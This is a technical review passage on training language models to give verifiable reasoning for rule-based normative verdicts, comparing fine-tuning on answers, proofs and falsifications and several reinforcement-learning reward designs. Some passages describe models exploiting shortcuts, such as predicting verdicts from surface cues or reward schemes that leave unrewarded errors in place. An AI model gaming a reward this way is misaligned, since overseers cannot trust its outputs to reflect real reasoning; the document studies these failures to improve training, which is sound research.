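Fan and colleagues list four conditions that weaken the effect: a loose connection between the steps and the outcome, shortcuts in the input, training that fails to reduce errors about the outcome, and a base model that is poor at step-by-step reasoning. In their experiments, average gains were only 2.5 to 5.4 points on tasks where an AI agent uses tools and success depends less directly on the validity of each step. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a base model that is poor at step-by-step reasoning, quickly became better at judging whether solutions were correct,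 but its ability to locate the errors peaked early and then declined.

Small verdict sets make two of these conditions harder to meet. A model can predict the verdict from a cue in the input, such as "emergency", which shrinks the first term of the bound. The last term grows because an invalid step often leaves the verdict unchanged. In mathematics one invalid step usually makes the answer wrong, but here someone who overlooks r1 entirely will still answer PERMITTED.

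Whatever cases are chosen, a bound of this form cannot guarantee more information about the steps than the outcome contains. A right-or-wrong outcome contains at most one bit, and a verdict from the five in NormWorlds-CF (the three familiar ones plus NO_CONCLUSION and CONFLICT_UNRESOLVED) contains at most about 2.3. A certificate that identifies one deciding rule out of eight and records whether each of the other seven is defeated can contain ten bits. A model rewarded for verdicts may learn to get all ten right, but this argument guarantees less than a quarter of them.

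## Fine-tuning on answers, proofs and falsifications compared

Experiments can directly measure how much of a certificate a model learns to produce from training on verdicts. Zhang fine-tuned one small base model on different mixtures of solver output from NormWorlds-CF. Each run started from the base model and used 896 training records and 280 steps. The first run used only verdicts, on original rule worlds and edited versions of them. The second added proof certificates, and the third added falsification certificates as well. The fourth used all three kinds of target, with extra practice on types of case that had caused errors earlier, such as those that require telling an unresolved conflict from one that a priority settles.

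The records came from a collection of 1,000 underlying worlds, with varied wording, names, rule labels and order of facts. All versions of a world were kept together in either the training data or the test data, so no test case was a reworded training case. A program scored the outputs and counted a certificate only if it was exactly right.

| Training targets | Verdicts | Proofs | Falsifications | Average |
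|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Answers | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Answers and proofs | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Answers, proofs and falsifications | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| All three, with extra practice on failure types | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The answer-only model gave the right verdict every time, but it gave an exact proof in only a tenth of cases and never produced an exact falsification. On verdicts alone, it would rank slightly above the third model, which could do all three tasks. The average is also misleading because it counts verdicts twice, once for original worlds and once for edited ones. The second model averages 0.75 without producing any correct falsifications.

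The second model's result is the more surprising one, because it wrote perfect proofs but scored zero on rejecting faulty claims. The falsification score reached 0.95 only when the training data included falsifications. Every run used the same number of records, so the falsifications replaced some of the others, but verdict and proof scores fell by at most three points.

These are single runs, so small differences between rows mean little. On a hundred test cases, the gap between 0.95 and 0.99 would be four cases. The jump from 0.00 to 0.95 is too large to dismiss for that reason. However, all the text came from templates, so the scores don't show how the models would perform on the prose of a real statute.

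### Why a proof is not enough to reject a rival

In the version of the archive case with no emergency, entry is FORBIDDEN. The proof certificate names r1 as the deciding rule, gives Alice's apprenticeship as the supporting fact and lists no defeated rules. A claim that entry is PERMITTED because r2 overrides r1 would be wrong, since r2 applies only to rescuers and Alice isn't one. Zhang's solver classifies this error as a missing precondition. The proof mentions neither r2 nor the missing rescue, so a model could write it perfectly without working out why r2 fails.

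With the emergency restored, the proof mentions both rules, but there is still only one proof and there are many faulty claims. "CONFLICT_UNRESOLVED, because r1 and r2 disagree" ignores the priority between the rules, and "OBLIGATED, because r2 applies" treats a permission as a duty. A model trained on proofs can learn to find the highest-ranked applicable rule and put it in one field and the rules it beats in another, without ever seeing a claim that needed checking.

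This explains how a model could learn proofs without learning falsification. It doesn't establish that this is what happened in the experiment.

### Did the models lack the reasoning or only the format?

The first two fine-tuned models had never seen a finished falsification certificate, so they may have been able to tell what was wrong with a claim without knowing how to fill in the certificate. Exact scoring would give them zero whether or not they could identify the error.

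The table's first row suggests that format matters a great deal. Before fine-tuning, the base model got 4% of verdicts right. Random guessing among the five possible verdicts would get about 20%, so the base model was probably failing to produce answers in the required form. The answer-only model's perfect score is further evidence that format matters. It covers edited worlds as well as original ones, and a crude cue such as "rescue means PERMITTED" would give wrong verdicts on many edits. The model may well have been tracking which rules apply and which of them takes precedence. If so, it had some of the knowledge that a certificate requires but no practice in reporting it.

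Zhang replies that the prompts already name the falsification task and its schema (the list of fields to fill in), and that the models got some fields right. The answer-only model correctly filled in the wrong-rule field in 56% of cases, and the model trained on answers and proofs correctly filled in the counter-rule field in 42%. Zhang concludes that the zeros reflect limited transfer to exact falsification certificates "under the current interface, not only a formatting failure".

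The partial scores are weak evidence for this. In a world with two rules, like the archive, a random guess at the rule is correct half the time. If the claim cites the rule it relies on, as in "FORBIDDEN, because r1 bars apprentices", a model can earn the partial score by copying that name into the field.

If anything, the 42% supports the objection. In cases like the archive, the counter-rule is the deciding rule from the proof. The model named the deciding rule correctly in every proof but often failed to write the counter-rule in a falsification. At least some of those failures seem to come from trouble with that form.

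The score of 0.00 suggests that the model almost never got one particular field right. If a certificate had four fields and a model got each one right half the time, independently of the others, about 6% of its certificates would be entirely right. The missed field is plausibly the error type, because neither verdicts nor proofs contain anything like it. If the scorer expects a fixed label for "defeated rule cited as decisive", a model that writes "r1 is overridden" has found the fault but still scores zero. A model that had no idea what was wrong would fail on the same field, so the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

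One of several further experiments that could separate the two explanations would teach the form with unrelated content. The model trained on answers and proofs would practise on false claims about, say, train timetables, with the same fields and error labels but no conflicts between rules. If it then scored close to 0.95 on normative cases, it had lacked only the form. If it filled in every field with an allowed value but still chose wrong values, it had lacked the reasoning.

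Multiple-choice falsification would test whether the model can diagnose an error without having to write a falsification. The model would see the rule world, a faulty claim and four possible diagnoses, and would answer with a letter. The diagnoses would have to be equally plausible without the claim, or the model could pick the right one by recognising the correct verdict. A score near 25%, the level expected from guessing, would show that the model could not diagnose the error.

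It would also help to know how many falsification examples the model needs. A form with about five fields should take a few dozen examples to learn, so a score still rising after several hundred would suggest that the model was learning something harder than the form. Another useful run would train on answers and falsifications without proofs. The existing runs add one kind of target at a time in a fixed order, so they cannot show whether learning to reject bad arguments also teaches a model to write good ones.

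### Evidence from counterexamples in mathematics

Mathematicians disprove a general claim by giving a counterexample, which is closer to a countermodel than to a falsification certificate. Comparing counterexamples with falsifications is still useful because researchers have trained models on counterexamples and measured format and success separately.

Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, built a set of 4,707 false conjectures, each made by removing one hypothesis from a true theorem in undergraduate algebra or analysis. For example, removing the hypothesis that b is odd from "if a and b are odd, then ab is odd" would make the claim false, with a = 3, b = 2 as a counterexample. Each conjecture has its own small program that checks whether a proposed counterexample satisfies the remaining hypotheses and violates the conclusion.

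They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,000 of these conjectures with correct counterexamples, which taught it the format of a counterexample but did not reliably teach it to refute conjectures. The share of outputs in the right format rose from 45% to 100%, while the share of correct counterexamples rose only from 30% to 35% on 201 test problems, a change that could be due to chance. In 31% of cases, up from 1%, the proposed object satisfied the remaining hypotheses but also the conclusion, as a = 3, b = 5 does in the example above.

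The training raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight sampled attempts from 49% to 64%. But format was clearly not the model's main obstacle, since removing the format problem entirely barely changed its success at the first attempt. It is less clear whether this also holds for normative falsification. Finding a mathematical counterexample can mean constructing a new object, while falsification in the archive mostly means selecting among rules and facts already on the page. That may be why fine-tuning took falsification to 0.95 in NormWorlds-CF but did so little for mathematical counterexamples.

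Training on disproofs alone also made the model reject true theorems. Zouak and colleagues gave it 347 true theorems in the same prompt style as the training problems. Before fine-tuning, it identified 27% of them as true. This figure understates its ability, because it often ran out of space before giving a verdict, but it rarely called a theorem false. After fine-tuning, it identified none as true in any of the four repetitions of the training. When asked directly whether each theorem was true or false, the fine-tuned model called 70% of them false. One of these was about when a sequence of continuous functions has a continuous limit, and the model's counterexample was a sequence that violates the theorem's assumptions.

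Every training conjecture was false, so nothing in training required the model to recognize a sound argument. The better mixtures in NormWorlds-CF include proofs of correct verdicts, which may keep a model from rejecting sound arguments. The falsification scores can't confirm this because the task tests only whether a model rejects invalid answers and certificates. A test of the model that scored 0.99 would need to include sound arguments and count how many it rejects. For normative questions, rejecting a sound argument matters as much as accepting an unsound one, since a model that found fault with every permission would wrongly keep Alice out of the archive.

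In *Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), an unfamiliar format is a less likely explanation for poor results. To disprove a claim in the paper's tests, a model must prove that a counterexample exists, so a disproof is an ordinary proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. The best model already trained to write Lean proofs still solved only 127 of 1,058 counterexample problems at the first attempt, while a system trained on counterexample problems solved 222.

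Li and colleagues attribute the weakness of existing provers to their training data, which contains few disproofs. This is consistent with the zero in NormWorlds-CF, where extensive practice at proving also left models weak at refuting. The comparison is imperfect, because the new system pairs one model that proposes counterexamples with another that proves them, so its advantage doesn't come from the data alone. Also, 127 is well above zero, so some skill carries over from proof to disproof when the output language is familiar. This is a further reason to suspect that the unfamiliar certificate contributed to the zeros.

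### Do intermediate steps improve the answers?

In NormWorlds-CF, training on proofs could not improve the verdicts, because answer-only training had already made them perfect. On tasks where answer-only training leaves errors, training on the steps can improve the answers. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on arithmetic word problems. The model reached 32.98% accuracy when trained to give only answers, and 60.20% when trained to write out the steps first.

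Part of that gain may come from writing out steps rather than from training on them, since writing gives the model more computation before it answers. A second set of runs helps separate the two effects by having the model work through several hidden states, internal vectors that never become text, and output only the answer. With the small GPT-2 model, training these hidden states on answers alone gave 18.3% accuracy, no better than the 18.7% of a model without them. Training that began with written steps and gradually replaced them with hidden states gave 31.2%. Both versions used hidden states and neither wrote out its steps, so the difference came from training on steps.

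The picture changes on ProntoQA, a set of questions that require chaining simple rules.

| Training | ProntoQA | Arithmetic (GPT-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 78.6% | 18.7% |
| Answers only, with hidden states | 78.6% | 18.3% |
| Written steps | 80.8% | 43.1% |
| Written steps gradually replaced by hidden states | 97.4% | 31.2% |

Writing out the steps more than doubled accuracy in arithmetic but added only 2.2 points on ProntoQA, where the answer is true or false and a guess is right half the time. Normative verdicts are more like ProntoQA than arithmetic in this respect. Step targets can still help a good deal on such questions, as the 97.4% result shows, but the benefit depended on how the model used them. Chen and colleagues scored only the answers, so none of these figures measures whether the written steps were valid.

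Better answers after training on steps don't show that the model learned from the content of the steps, either. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.5 billion parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes. They trained some only on solutions and others also on traces, which list the squares a standard search algorithm examined, in order. The models trained on traces did much better, but they often produced an invalid trace before a correct path. Models whose training data paired each maze with a trace from another maze did about as well as those trained on the correct traces, and did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

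This seems to conflict with Altabaa and colleagues' theory, in which steps unrelated to the answer bring no gain. Perhaps the mismatched traces helped in a way the theory leaves out, for instance by giving the model more tokens to compute with. Better answers are therefore poor evidence that a model has learned the procedure in its training data. Zhang's proof scores avoid this problem because the program checks the certificate itself, and a model that had learned proofs belonging to other rule worlds would fail. But the scores don't show that the model uses the proof to reach its verdict.

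### Do models trained on proofs write sound ones?

Early work on training language models to produce rule-based proofs used small theories in simple English. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) trained a model to read a list of facts and rules and then generate both an answer and a proof. For example, the model could prove that Charlie is young from "Charlie is blue", "If someone is blue then they are kind" and "Kind people are young". ProofWriter wrote its proofs as text, whereas an earlier system, PRover, assembled them by classifying which facts and rules belonged in them. The rules have no priorities, so a proof never has to show that one rule defeats another.

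On questions like those in training, ProofWriter gave 99.2% correct answers and 96.2% exactly correct proofs. The gap widened when questions required longer proofs. A model trained on proofs of up to three steps and tested on proofs of five steps got 72.9% of answers right but only 27.4% of proofs. In a variant of the task that also allowed the answer "unknown", the figures were 93.7% and 35.1%. So even a model trained on proofs can give right answers with wrong proofs when questions are harder than those it was trained on.

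Tafjord and colleagues largely solved this by training a second version of the model to derive one conclusion at a time and add it to the list of facts before the next step. This version got 98.9% of answers and 87.8% of proofs right on five-step problems in the original task. Its proofs also show the steps it actually took, whereas a proof written all at once may be an after-the-fact rationalisation.

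The form of the steps also matters. In *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on logic problems with solutions in four styles. One style used ordinary English, and the other three used logical symbols. Of these three, the "structured" style defines every symbol before reasoning, the "filtered" style also removes facts the proof doesn't need, and the "direct" style skips the definitions. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B. Answer accuracy is for FLD, a collection of artificial deduction problems. The other columns give the share of solutions in which every step was valid and the share in which every step applied a single rule.

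| Training format | Right answers | All steps valid | All steps apply one rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, worked example in prompt | 41.0% | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| English | 67.5% | 40.9% | 13.0% |
| Symbols, structured | 63.2% | 35.0% | 24.7% |
| Symbols, filtered | 66.7% | 21.8% | 12.4% |
| Symbols, direct | 52.8% | 33.7% | 25.1% |

No format was best at everything. English and filtered symbols led to almost the same answer accuracy, but English produced nearly twice as many fully valid solutions. On the longest problems, which needed 16 to 19 steps, the filtered style gave 62.5% right answers against 46.0% for English. With the other base model, Qwen-2.5-7B, the structured style produced more fully valid solutions than English (35.3% against 27.6%).

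Zhou and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on answers alone, so their results compare forms of step supervision but do not show how much steps add to answers. Another language model judged whether each step was valid. It agreed with human checks on over 98% of 200 steps, but errors accumulate because every step in a solution has to pass. If the judge were wrong about 2% of steps, independently, it would make at least one mistake in about 18% of ten-step solutions. That is enough to obscure small differences in the table, though probably not the one between 40.9% and 21.8%.

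A program that checks certificates exactly avoids this source of error, but the skills it measures can still be narrow. Zhang also took a model with near-perfect scores on one collection of artificial cases and tested it on another from the same environment, the groups of related rule worlds used in the later reinforcement learning stage. The model had to state in a certificate which arguments were accepted, defeated or undecided, and it got every field right in only 7.5% of cases. Fine-tuning on such certificates for 600 more steps raised this to 77.5%.

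## Rewarding answers, exact records or partial structure

The models in NormWorlds-CF learned to write certificates through supervised fine-tuning, by imitating finished ones. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own outputs, and the developer must decide which parts earn reward. Zhang compared three options: rewarding only the answer, rewarding only records that are right in every detail, and giving partial credit. In each case, the model sees two versions of a rule world and describes what changed between them.

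### Paired edits and the change record

The task has 270 families of rule worlds. Each family contains an original world and four edited versions, and pairing each original with its edited versions gives 1,080 pairs. There are four kinds of edit, illustrated here with the archive.

| Kind of edit | Example | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | List r2 before r1 | None |
| Irrelevant addition | Add a rule about borrowing umbrellas | None |
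| Change to a supporting fact | Delete Alice's emergency | PERMITTED becomes FORBIDDEN |
| Change to a priority | Delete r2 > r1 | PERMITTED becomes CONFLICT_UNRESOLVED |

For each pair the model writes a change record with five fields. If the edit deletes the archive's priority, the record should contain roughly this:

- kind of edit: change to a priority
- answer: changed from PERMITTED to CONFLICT_UNRESOLVED
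- support: r2 no longer decides the case, and the priority r2 > r1 is gone
- argument statuses: r2 was accepted and r1 defeated, and both are now undecided
- attacks: r1's attack on r2, which the priority used to block, now stands

After a reordering or an irrelevant addition, the answer stays the same and the last three fields should be empty. In pilot runs, Zhang instead asked for complete certificates for both worlds, but a failure could then come from bad reasoning, bad formatting or excessive length. The change record is shorter and easier to score thousands of times during training.

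The two verdicts do not determine the kind of edit. In the archive without its priority, for example, adding r2 > r1 changes CONFLICT_UNRESOLVED to PERMITTED, and so does deleting Alice's apprenticeship. But a model can often identify the edit without applying any rules, by comparing the two texts line by line and finding that a priority was added or removed, for instance. The answer, support and status fields test normative reasoning better, because the model has to work out the edit's consequences to fill them in.

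The idea of paired edits comes from software testing. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed checking programs whose correct output is unknown by comparing their outputs on related inputs. A route finder for two-way roads, for instance, should report the same shortest distance from a to c as from c to a. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, took a similar approach to language tasks, editing test questions slightly, usually in ways that changed the right answer. Models scored up to 25% lower on the edited questions. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) lists edits that should leave the output equivalent, such as adding spaces, and edits that should change it, such as substituting antonyms.

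In those tests, the program or model handles each version separately and the tester compares the outputs. Zhang's models see both versions at once and describe the difference themselves. A correct change record therefore doesn't guarantee that the model would give the right verdict on each world if asked separately.

### Three ways to score a record

The answer-only reward depends on the answer field and nothing else in the content of the record. The exact-record reward, which Zhang calls sparse, gives its main credit only if every field is right. The partial-credit reward, called metamorphic-relation GRPO or MR-GRPO, adds up several scores. In simplified form it is

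R = a × (kind of edit right) + b × (changed or unchanged right) − c × (changed or unchanged wrong) + credit for the change fields

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. "Changed or unchanged" refers to the two halves of the table above. A model that mistakes a priority edit for a fact edit is wrong about the kind of edit, but right that something changed. The credit for the change fields also depends on which half the pair belongs to. For a reordering or an irrelevant addition, the model earns it by reporting the same answer and leaving the other fields empty. For the other edits, it earns some credit for putting changes in the appropriate fields, even if it lists the wrong items. All three rewards also include terms for format and length.

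Suppose the edit deletes the archive's priority. The model correctly reports the new answer, the new statuses and the attack, but it calls the edit a change to a supporting fact and omits the lost priority from its support field. The table below compares the scores for this record, a perfect record and one that reports no change anywhere. The weights are illustrative and leave out format and length. Partial credit gives one point for the exact kind of edit, one for correctly reporting that something changed (or minus one for getting this wrong), and one for each of the four change fields, with half a point for a field that is partly right.

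| Output | Answer-only (maximum 1) | Exact record (maximum 1) | Partial credit (maximum 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect record | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Near miss | 1 | 0 | 4.5 |
| "Nothing changed" throughout | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Only partial credit ranks the three outputs correctly. Answer-only reward gives the near miss full marks, and exact-record reward scores it no higher than a record that misses the edit entirely.

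Rewards for generating database queries have the same two faults. *Reward Blindness* (Muraleedharan Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026) considers a reward that checks only whether a query returns the correct result. A query that joins an unnecessary table but returns the right count earns 1, so the model has no incentive to drop the table. A query with the right structure that writes "Female" where the database has "F" earns 0, the same as a completely nonsensical query.

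To make the first fault precise, they define a reward's sensitivity to a type of error as

| average reward with the error − average reward without it |

and prove that if the sensitivity is zero, outputs with and without the error have the same average advantage. This corresponds to the case in which Wen and colleagues' α and β are equal. In a simulation of GRPO with a result-only reward, errors that never affected the result stayed at their initial rate of 20% after 2,000 steps, while visible errors fell from 30% to 0.4%.

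The theorem allows an unrewarded error to become more or less common if it tends to occur with something that affects the reward. In a change record, the kind of edit and the answer field are closely related, so rewarding only the answer could still change the label. The reward doesn't ensure that this change is an improvement.

### The 1.7-billion-parameter model

In the smaller of two experiments, Zhang took a Qwen3-1.7B model that already had some training with the exact-record reward and trained it for 60 more steps in three separate runs, one for each reward. The test used 240 pairs from 60 new families, with 60 pairs for each kind of edit.

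| Measure | Exact record | Answer-only | Partial credit | Always answering "priority" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of edit | 0.242 | 0.221 | 0.338 | 0.250 |
| Changed or unchanged | 0.292 | 0.267 | 0.375 | 0.500 |
| Answer field | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.038 | n/a |

The model trained with partial credit is clearly the best at identifying the kind of edit, and the models trained with the other two rewards are close to chance. The partial-credit model's lead comes entirely from pairs in which something changed. It correctly labelled 48 of the 60 priority edits and 33 of the 60 fact edits, but none of the reorderings or irrelevant additions, for a total score of 81 out of 240 (0.338).

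The model may have recognised unchanged pairs but confused the two kinds, and the second row of the table allows for this. The model got 90 pairs right on this measure, only nine more than before. Even if all nine were unchanged pairs, it would have recognised 9 out of 120. A program that labelled every pair a priority edit would score higher on this row than any of the three models.

Gardner and colleagues suggest a stricter measure for edited test items, which counts a family of related items as correct only if the model gets all of them right. Every family in Zhang's test includes a reordering and an irrelevant addition, so the partial-credit model would score zero out of 60.

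The model still had some ability to distinguish priority edits from fact edits. It labelled 81 of the 120 changed pairs correctly, which is well beyond what luck would explain, since a model that ignored the pairs' content could expect at most 60 correct labels, whatever mixture it used. The model trained with exact-record reward labelled 57 correctly.

Zhang also reports that partial credit reduced the share of labels on the wrong side of the changed/unchanged divide from 0.575 to 0.433 compared with exact-record reward. Partial credit produced 34 fewer errors but only 20 more correct classifications, because the number of outputs counted as neither right nor wrong rose from 32 to 46. These outputs presumably contained no usable label.

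None of these models filled in the answer field correctly in more than 12 of 240 records, and the reward that depended on this field made no difference to its accuracy. The run therefore does not show how the rewards affect detailed change records, and Zhang treats it only as evidence about learning to tell changed pairs from unchanged ones. Even that seems generous, because a model that labels almost every pair as changed has not learned to tell the two apart.

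### The 4-billion-parameter model

In the larger and more informative experiment, Zhang took a version of Qwen3-4B fine-tuned on the task's format and trained it for 40 steps under each reward, with three random seeds per reward. The figures are averages over the seeds on the same 240 test pairs.

| Measure | Exact record | Answer-only | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of edit | 0.608 | 0.540 | 0.594 |
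| Changed or unchanged | 0.790 | 0.703 | 0.781 |
| Answer field | 0.610 | 0.743 | 0.747 |
| Support field | 0.562 | 0.597 | 0.621 |
| Status field | 0.571 | 0.565 | 0.600 |
| All four change fields exact | 0.431 | 0.435 | 0.443 |

Answer-only reward produced accuracy 13 points higher than exact-record reward on the answer field, but 9 points lower on whether anything had changed. Partial credit came within a percentage point of the better one on each measure. The three rewards barely differed in how often they led to a fully correct set of change fields, with rates from 0.431 to 0.443, a gap of about three pairs out of 240. Exact-record reward had the lowest rate, although it was the only one aimed directly at complete records.

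Zhang found that answer-only training made the model predict changes more often, especially changes to a supporting fact. This helped on pairs where the answer had changed, but the model also began to predict changes in pairs where there were none. In the archive example, such a model might wrongly predict that listing r2 before r1 changes the grounds for letting Alice in.

A plausible explanation is that the label affects how the model fills in the answer. After writing "change to a supporting fact", the model is more likely to look for a new verdict and report it. On changed pairs, outputs with a change label then earn the reward much more often than outputs without one. On unchanged pairs, a false change label reduces the reward only slightly, as long as the model still reports the same answer.

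Invented figures illustrate how lopsided this can be. Suppose half the outputs carry a change label. On changed pairs, 80% of outputs with a change label get the answer field right, against 10% of those without. On unchanged pairs, the figures are 85% and 90%. The advantage gap, (α − β)/σ, is then 1.41 in favour of change labels on changed pairs, but only 0.15 against them on unchanged pairs. If the model can't yet tell the pairs apart reliably, the stronger push towards change labels will affect both kinds of pair.

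### Groups with nothing to compare

GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of outputs, so exact-record reward has a further problem if complete records are rare. For rewards of 0 or 1, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the update for a question is

σ × (average direction of the correct outputs − average direction of the incorrect ones)

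where a direction is the change in the model's parameters that would make an output more probable. If k of G outputs are correct, σ = √(k(G − k))/G. This is largest when half are correct and zero when all or none are. For a question the model answers correctly with probability p, the chance of a group with no signal is p^G + (1 − p)^G. At a success rate of 5%, two thirds of groups of eight teach the model nothing.

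In Zhang's larger experiment, every output got the same reward in 44% of groups under exact-record reward, 32% under answer-only reward and 11% under partial credit. In most of the 44%, every output probably had some error, and exact-record reward could not distinguish the near misses from the rest. Equal rewards aren't a loss when every record is perfect, but such groups would also get equal rewards under partial credit, where only 11% of groups did.

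*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found a similar pattern in very different tasks. An all-or-nothing reward worked for mazes, which the model could already solve fairly often, but gave little useful signal on two harder puzzles that the model almost never solved. Rewarding intermediate steps provided a useful signal on those puzzles before the model could often solve them fully.

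However, fewer tied groups do not necessarily mean more useful training. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies small differences. If three near misses score 4.5 and a fourth scores 4.6, the fourth gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a single correct answer among three wrong ones. The model learns something useful if the extra tenth of a point reflects a better record, but it may instead reflect a slight difference in length.

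A developer can also handle tied groups by discarding them and sampling other questions, which leaves the reward unchanged. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, tried this when training Qwen3-4B to classify contracts, peer reviews and hospital records. Their reward depended only on the final label, as in answer-only training on verdicts. At the start of reinforcement learning, only 19% to 29% of groups contained both right and wrong answers. Replacing the other groups with mixed ones let the model reach its best performance three to five times faster, but improved the final scores by only about one point.

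They also had to balance the classes. Without balancing, a model trained to predict hospital readmissions predicted them for 6% of patients, when the true rate was 22%. This is another case of a label-only reward pushing a model towards one answer, here the majority class. Zhang's training pairs were balanced across the four kinds of edit, so balance alone evidently does not prevent this.

These results suggest adding a run to Zhang's comparison that combines exact-record reward with discarding tied groups. If that run caught up with partial credit on the answer and support fields, partial credit would help mainly by producing fewer ties. If it still lagged behind, the content of the partial scores would matter as well. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends recording the share of tied groups from the first step, because learning can stop while the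 other indicators still look normal.

### New kinds of rule world

Zhang also tested the smaller model on 240 pairs from 60 families with structures absent from training, such as chains of priorities. In a chain, r3 might override r2 and r2 override r1, so the solver has to follow two links to settle a conflict between r3 and r1. Exact-record reward and partial credit both scored 0.258 on identifying the kind of edit, two pairs better than always giving the same answer. Partial credit reduced the share of labels on the wrong side of the changed/unchanged divide from 0.667 to 0.571.

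Earlier work on edited training data gives some reason to expect poor transfer. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) trained models on one kind of edit, such as adding a negation, and tested them on others. Models trained this way may learn only the features that the edits changed. Zhang's test instead kept the same four kinds of edit and changed the structure of the rule worlds, but in both cases the training examples covered only part of what the model needed to learn.

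The tie is weak evidence against partial credit itself. The smaller model couldn't recognise unchanged pairs or fill in the answer field even on familiar structures, so it had little skill to transfer. Testing the 4-billion-parameter model on priority chains would be much more informative, because that model had learned enough for a drop in performance to be meaningful.

### How far to trust the differences

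For the smaller model, Zhang reports a statistical test comparing label accuracy after training with partial credit and with exact-record reward. If the two trained models were equally accurate, a difference as large as the one observed would have a probability of about 0.0006. The test accounts for variation from the choice of test pairs, though it treats the four pairs from a family as independent. It does not account for variation between training runs, since training again with another random seed would produce a different model.

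The choice of random seed matters much more in some studies than in others. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained an AI agent with an outcome-only reward from one fine-tuned starting point, and three seeds gave success rates of 46.8%, 48.0% and 48.8%. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured how strongly a model's behaviour depended on its stated reasoning, and the results varied more between seeds than between the two rewards it compared. For one of those rewards, the effect was positive with two seeds and negative with the third.

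The textbook formula for comparing two averages gives a rough estimate of how many seeds are needed. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points, it takes about 16 seeds per reward to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain at the usual 5% significance level, and about 98 to detect a 2-point gain. The number needed rises with the square of the standard deviation and falls with the square of the gain. With the same 5-point standard deviation, three seeds are roughly enough to detect the 13-point difference on the answer field. Detecting the 9-point loss on whether anything changed would take about five seeds, or two if the standard deviation were 3 points. Zhang reports that partial credit beat answer-only reward on this measure with every seed, which makes the loss more credible. Detecting the 1.2-point difference in fully correct change fields would take about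 11 seeds even if the standard deviation were only 1 point.

There is therefore reasonably good evidence that answer-only reward improves the answer field but makes models worse at recognising unchanged pairs, and that partial credit avoids most of this decline. There is no good evidence that any of the three rewards is better at producing complete records. Partial credit also does better on Zhang's summary scores. On one of them it scores 0.800, compared with 0.768 for exact-record reward, but that score closely resembles part of the partial-credit reward, so a model trained on that reward should do well on it.

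Zhang compares the rewards with one another and not with the model before reinforcement learning, so the results don't show how much any of the rewards improved it. An improvement alone also wouldn't show that the content of the reward caused it. *Checking the Checkers* describes experiments in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, although the effect mostly did not appear in other model families. Zhang used models from the later Qwen3 series, and training them with random rewards would show whether they respond the same way.

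MR-GRPO also combines partial credit with scoring that depends on the kind of edit. A run that gave the same credit for each correct field, whatever the edit, would show whether edit-dependent scoring adds anything to partial credit.

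## Argument engines and proof checkers as the source of reward

In NormWorlds-CF, the solver compares a model's record with one it has already computed. A checker can instead test any argument a model writes, so more than one response can earn the reward. Two experiments from 2026 trained models this way, one with an engine that handles exceptions and priorities and the other with the proof checker Lean, and both report large gains. To show that checking reasons caused those gains, an experiment would need a second run that rewarded only answers but was otherwise identical, and a count of valid reasons after each run. Neither experiment has both, but a few others come closer.

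### Training against an argumentation engine

Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026), in *ArgGYM*, trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B with rewards from an argumentation engine, a program that builds the arguments a set of facts and rules allows and works out which claims survive attack. Six of the twelve tasks mostly involve analysing a case, such as giving the status of certain claims or finding where the support for a claim breaks down. In the other six, the model must change a case so that a given claim comes out accepted or defeated. For example, if the archive's priority is deleted, the model might have to supply a priority that makes Alice's entry permitted. If it answers r2 > r1, the engine adds that priority, recomputes the case and checks the result, so the answer doesn't need to match a stored solution.

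The training used GRPO on freshly generated cases. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it was completely right and 0 otherwise, except that four of the analysis tasks also gave partial credit. Answers longer than 40,960 tokens earned 0. The test set had 1,440 cases not used in training.

| Held-out cases | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 20.4% | 53.3% |
| Constructing arguments (6 tasks) | 24.4% | 80.0% |
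| Analysing cases (6 tasks) | 16.4% | 26.6% |
| Combinations of task and level absent from training | 15.5% | 45.2% |
| Levels above any in training | 6.2% | 38.4% |

The model clearly learned something that carries over to new cases, but it learned construction far better than analysis. It now succeeds about nine times in ten when asked to defeat a claim, defend one, or do both at once. One possible reason for the gap is that a construction task accepts many solutions, so a model with a dependable way to defeat a claim may not need to know the status of every other argument in the case.

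In the analysis task closest to writing a proof certificate, the model must give the complete derivation of an accepted claim, and its success rate did not change. In the task closest to falsification, it must explain why a claim fails and which arguments cause the failure. The model could earn partial credit on this task in training, but the task was not among the three that account for most of the gain in analysis. So the model became much better at making a claim succeed or fail, but not much better at explaining why an existing claim succeeds or fails.

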